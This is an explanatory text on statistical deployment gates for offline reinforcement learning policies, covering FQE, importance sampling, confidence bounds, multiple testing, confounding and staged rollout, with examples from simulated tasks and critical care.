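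The algorithm uses importance sampling instead of FQE. Thomas and colleagues tried computing a lower bound from the weighted returns with a concentration inequality, which gives the lowest bounds; Student's t-test, which assumes the average return is roughly normal; and a bootstrap. In a test with 100,000 simulated samples from a skewed distribution, the concentration inequality never gave a 95% bound above the true mean. The bootstrap did so about 5% of the time, as intended, and the t-test did so less often on small samples.

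The algorithm uses a fifth of the trajectories to search for a promising policy and reserves the rest for a single test of that policy. With little data, the search can settle on a policy that looks excellent but fails the test. To reduce this problem, Thomas and colleagues used cross-validation to decide how far the new policy could move from the current one. The search never uses the test data, so errors in the search don't affect the test's error rate.

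The experiments tested the method on a 4 × 4 grid, the Mountain Car driving task and a simulator of online advertising built from a large company's data. The threshold was the initial policy's estimated performance, and δ was 5%. In Mountain Car, no policy change passed the test based on the concentration inequality with 50 trajectories, but changes did pass with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

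Thomas and colleagues also ran a version that repeats the whole process, collecting new trajectories with the best policy approved so far. It never approved a policy below the threshold on the grid or in the advertising task, and did so less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car. These rates are well below 5%, but they don't show that the bounds would be as reliable for bad candidates. Approving a candidate that is better than the initial policy can't be an error of this kind, and the search was designed to find such candidates.

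Importance sampling is useful here because its estimate is too low on average when returns are never negative and the log lacks some of the target policy's actions. In the earlier dosing example, the logged doses are 4 mg and 6 mg, and the new policy always gives 8 mg. Every trajectory gets a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero and the policy fails. FQE fitted with straight lines estimates the value at 8, even if the dose is toxic and the policy's true value is 2. With a threshold of 5 and enough data, the policy would pass the FQE gate and be deployed.

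The drawback is that importance sampling needs a lot of data when episodes are long. A deployment test based on FQE can work with much less, but its error rate then depends on the function class and on how well the logged data covers the new policy.

### Checking constraints with FQE

The constrained learning method of Le and colleagues minimises a main cost while keeping other costs within given limits. Each round works like this:

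1. Learn a policy with fitted Q-iteration, using the main cost plus a weighted penalty for each constrained cost.
2. Estimate the policy's main and constrained costs with FQE.
3. Raise the penalty weights for costs above their limits relative to the others, and repeat.

The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds once a measure of the remaining gap from the best solution is small enough.

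The first experiment used FrozenLake, an 8 × 8 grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The log contained 5,000 trajectories from a behaviour policy that took the shortest path but sometimes moved randomly. Le and colleagues limited the cost of falling into a hole to 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's cost. When they ran the learned policies, this cost was always within the limit. The main cost approached that of a policy trained by direct interaction without the constraint.

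The car-racing task was harder because each state was an image and the goals conflicted. A fast car cuts corners and brakes often, but the constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane. The log had about 94,000 transitions from 1,500 trajectories, and each limit was 75% of the corresponding cost of a policy trained by direct interaction. The mixture exceeded the braking limit in several early rounds, but the final mixture satisfied both constraints and drove about as fast as a policy trained without constraints.

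These checks compared FQE's point estimates with the limits and made no allowance for uncertainty. As the first table shows, a policy exactly at the limit passes such a check half the time. This matters for constrained learning because the best policy often lies close to a limit, especially when the goals conflict. The algorithm also learned and checked the policies on the same log. Le and colleagues prove a bound on how far the returned policy can exceed its limits, but it assumes Bellman completeness and allows a margin above each limit.

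The results are encouraging because the final policies met the constraints when run in the simulators. In a hospital, nobody could check this before deployment, so the same procedure would need a held-out log and upper bounds on the costs.

Even then, a constraint on a mixture of policies limits only their average cost. If a mixture chooses with equal probability between two policies with costs of 0.02 and 0.18, its cost is 0.1. Le and colleagues suggest using FQE's estimates to pick a single policy from the mixture if one is needed. That policy should then have its own test.

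### Testing many policies

A 5% error rate applies to a single test. If someone tests 20 unacceptable policies at 5% each and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the error rate by the number of tests, here to 0.25% per policy. The chance that any unacceptable policy passes is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

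With normal errors, this widens the margin from 1.645 standard errors to 2.81. Shrinking the margin back to its original size would take about 2.9 times as much data.

The same problem arises when an organisation tests a new policy every month. Thomas and colleagues originally gave 2δ as the limit on the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ, capped at 1. With δ at 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer provides any guarantee.

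Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also biases that estimate upward. Suppose 20 policies are all worth 5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.45. The highest estimate will be about 5.84 on average. An analyst who chooses a policy using one part of the log therefore has to estimate its value again on another part.

Training causes the same bias less visibly, because a learning algorithm may compare thousands of policies before it returns one. If a few patients happened to do well after an unusual treatment, the algorithm may recommend that treatment, and FQE on the same patients will make it look good again. Dividing the error rate by the number of policies is impractical here, so the usual remedy is to set some data aside for evaluation. As with resampling, the split should be by patient or episode.

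Splitting the data removes the bias from shared noise, but it doesn't fill in what is missing from it. If neither half has any 8 mg doses, straight lines fitted to each half will have the same error at that dose.

Thomas and colleagues also tried reusing the test data in later rounds, along with the new trajectories. The old test results had influenced which policies the algorithm ran and proposed next, so the formal guarantee no longer held after the first change of policy. They argued that the bias was small and worth accepting for a larger test set. The low error rates above come from this version, but they don't show that reuse is safe when a search optimizes much more heavily against the test data.

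### Bounding several candidates at once

Sometimes there are only a few candidates and the analyst wants to compare them all on the same test data. Simultaneous bounds allow this because they hold for all the candidates at once, with the stated probability. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose N in best-of-N sampling, where a language model generates N answers to each question and a separate scoring model picks the one with the highest score.

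A larger N gives more answers to choose from, but also more chances to pick one that scores well only because of a flaw in the scoring model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall. When accuracy fell, choosing N by the average score would have given too large a value.

Their "Safe Improvement" rule works like this:

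1. For each candidate N above 1, estimate the improvement over N = 1 from logged answers with known rewards.
2. Subtract a multiple of its standard error to get a lower bound. The multiple is the same for every N and is large enough for all the bounds to hold together about 95% of the time.
3. Choose the N with the highest lower bound. If no bound is positive, keep N = 1.

They find the multiple by simulating the largest standardised error across the candidates. With eight candidates, dividing the 5% error rate equally among them would give a multiple of about 2.5. If all the errors were perfectly correlated, 1.645 would be enough. The simulation accounts for the actual correlations, so it usually gives a multiple between the two.

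In the GSM8K tests, a rule that took the highest estimate chose an N that did worse than N = 1 more often than this rule did. The guarantee is approximate for a finite log and becomes exact only as the log grows. It also requires the scoring and reward models to come from data outside the test log.

A simulated test by Schweisthal and colleagues shows the risk of relying on a fitted function, although it doesn't use FQE because each question involves only one decision. At N = 256, they deliberately used a faulty reward model. Averaging its predictions gave an error of 0.369 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the 95% intervals contained the true value because they were only 0.004 wide. A doubly robust correction reduced the average error to 0.003, and 94% of its intervals contained the true value. FQE also averages a fitted function's predictions, so a deployment decision based on its estimates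 can fail in the same way if the function isn't checked.

### Problems a log may not reveal

**Conditions can change after deployment.** Every method in this section assumes that rewards and transitions will stay as they were in the log. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate otherwise, and note that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. Using recent data and monitoring the results after deployment can help.

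An analyst can also recalculate the estimate for specific changes in the mix of patients. In the earlier hospital example, mildly ill patients had a predicted value of 9 and severely ill patients 1, so an equal mixture was worth 5. With a threshold of 4, the policy would be unacceptable if more than 62.5% of patients arrived severely ill. This calculation doesn't help if the illness starts to respond differently to treatment.

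**Unrecorded facts may have influenced the logged actions.** Suppose half the patients are strong and half are frail, but only the physicians know which. They give a drug to 90% of strong patients and 10% of frail ones. These are the survival rates:

| Patients | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 80% |
| Frail | 30% | 50% |
| Everyone in the log | 84% | 53% |

FQE would estimate 84% survival if everyone received the drug, because most logged patients who received it were strong. True survival would be 60%, worse than the current 68.5%. Half the rows include the drug, so coverage looks excellent, and more data would only bring the lower bound closer to 84%.

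A partial remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the decision. In this example, half the patients receive the drug, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. If the hidden trait could change those odds by a factor of up to 2 in either direction, the lowest survival rate compatible with the log would be 76%, still above 68.5%. The decision would change at a factor of about 2.9. The actual factor is 9, so an analyst who thought that 2 was the limit would still deploy the harmful policy. Analysts can't determine the right factor from the log, so people who know how the physicians made their decisions have to choose it.

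**The reward may leave out a harm.** A policy that discharges patients early can score well on length of stay while more of them die at home. If the log records the harm, the analyst can define a new cost and run FQE again, as Le and colleagues did when they added a cost for falling into holes to existing FrozenLake trajectories. If nobody followed the patients after discharge, the analyst has to collect new data.

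**The log may contain no disasters.** If disasters occur in 0.3% of episodes, a log of 1,000 independent episodes has about a 5% chance of containing none. If each disaster lowers the return by 10,000, this rate lowers the average return by 30. A bootstrap only resamples the logged episodes, so if none of them contains a disaster, its interval leaves out this loss.

Concentration inequalities do better than the t-test because they take the worst possible return into account. If 1,000 trial episodes of a policy all had the highest possible return of 1, the t-test would give a lower bound of 1, while the inequality of Thomas and colleagues would give about 0.991. The lower figure allows for disasters in nearly 1% of episodes. But if the episodes come from another policy and the analyst uses FQE, the new policy might cause disasters far more often than that. Simulators, records of near misses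 and fixed limits on actions can reduce this risk, but they all rely on someone anticipating the kind of disaster.

### Evidence from critical care

These problems are especially serious in intensive care, where researchers can rarely test a treatment policy directly. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose between policies for treating sepsis. They used simulated patients so they could calculate each policy's true value. They trained 96 policies on 10,000 episodes and evaluated them on another 10,000, repeating the experiment ten times.

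FQE's estimates had the highest rank correlation with the policies' true values, at 0.89. Weighted importance sampling achieved 0.74, a model of the environment 0.66, and a hybrid of FQE and importance sampling 0.64. The importance-sampling estimates for policies with positive true values covered almost the whole scale from −1 to 1, so they would be a noisy basis for deciding whether to deploy a policy, even though they ranked the policies fairly well.

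To avoid running FQE on every policy, Tang and Wiens also tried using importance sampling to pick the 24 most promising policies and FQE to choose among them. This took about a quarter as many FQE runs, and the chosen policies were at least as good as those chosen by FQE alone. With only 500 evaluation episodes, however, importance sampling was less reliable at picking the 24.

This supports using FQE to choose a candidate policy, but its use in deciding whether to deploy one wasn't tested. The experiment used no threshold or confidence bound, and its main evaluation data came from a policy that chose treatments at random, which gave much better coverage than hospital data would. A deployment decision would also need a third set of patients to test the chosen policy. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that they fit the FQE networks and computed the estimates on the same evaluation data, which may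 violate the assumptions behind theoretical guarantees.

With real patients, the methods can disagree badly and nobody knows which one is right. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, evaluated six learning methods on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They used one reward for survival and another for short stays, and varied the weight on each. These are the estimates with all the weight on survival, with the width of the confidence interval in brackets:

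| Learning method | Weighted importance sampling | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.529 (0.002) |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.502 (0.002) |
| Adaptive Pareto Q-learning | 0.760 (0.889) | 0.325 (0.002) |
| Conditioned Pareto Q-learning | 0.707 (0.918) | 0.352 (0.002) |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.664 (0.002) | 0.574 (0.002) |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.045 (0.824) | 0.529 (0.003) |

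The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, behaviour cloning would pass under FQE but fail under importance sampling. With a threshold of 0.6, all six policies would fail under FQE, but conservative Q-learning and the double deep Q-network would pass under importance sampling.

The narrow FQE intervals aren't enough to decide whether to deploy the policy. Bansal and Sharma don't explain how they computed them, and ignoring errors in the fitted Q-function can produce intervals this narrow. Narrow importance-sampling intervals can also mislead, for instance if a few patients with similar outcomes have nearly all the weight.

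Because behaviour cloning imitates the clinicians, anyone with the data could check the estimates of its value against the average return of the logged patients. A large gap would point to a problem with the estimation method or the imitation. Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer is promising under both measures, but FQE ranks the double deep Q-network first when all the weight is on survival, and neither result would justify deploying a policy.

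### A procedure for using the gate

A team that wants to use FQE for such a decision could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the rules.** Before looking at any estimates, write down the reward, the threshold, the error rate and the limits on any harms. If the policy has to pass several tests, decide how they will share the error rate.

2. **Split the log by patient or episode.** Use one part to train policies and a second to choose between them. Keep a third for the final test, and don't reuse it after a failure without correcting for the extra test.

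3. **Check coverage.** Look for states where the new policy would often take actions that are rare in the log, and ask people who know the domain about unrecorded reasons for the logged actions. If the method uses weights, calculate the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the one-state example with 500 go rows and 500 stop rows, the always-go policy has weights of 2 and 0, so its effective sample size is 500.

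4. **Compute the bound on the final part of the log.** Bound the difference from the current policy if its value is the threshold. Repeat the calculation with a richer function class and, where possible, a doubly robust correction. Treat a large disagreement as a failure instead of choosing the most favourable answer.

5. **Keep the current policy if coverage fails, even if the bound passes.** This rule would stop the 8 mg policy. The team can collect more data or restrict the new policy to actions that the log covers.

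6. **Deploy in stages.** First record what the new policy would do without acting on it, to find implausible actions. Then use it in a small, randomly chosen share of episodes, with a rule for stopping. Suppose a gate with constant functions has approved the policy that always stops. If 5% of episodes use it, the average value falls by 0.25 instead of 5, and the first few returns of zero reveal the mistake.

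The returns from these episodes estimate the new policy's value without FQE or its assumptions about the function class. In the noisy one-state example, 100 episodes under the always-go policy give a standard error of about 0.23, half that of FQE with 1,000 logged rows. But checking the results every week is also repeated testing, so the stopping rule has to allow for it. Rare disasters are still hard to rule out, since even 300 episodes without one are compatible with a rate of 1%.

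Each stage also adds data about the states and actions that matter for the next policy. In Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues compared a single round of learning with repeated rounds that collected new data under each approved policy. With 200 trajectories in total, a single round reached an average normalised return of about 0.6, while repeated rounds reached between 0.7 and 0.86, using either the t-test or the bootstrap.
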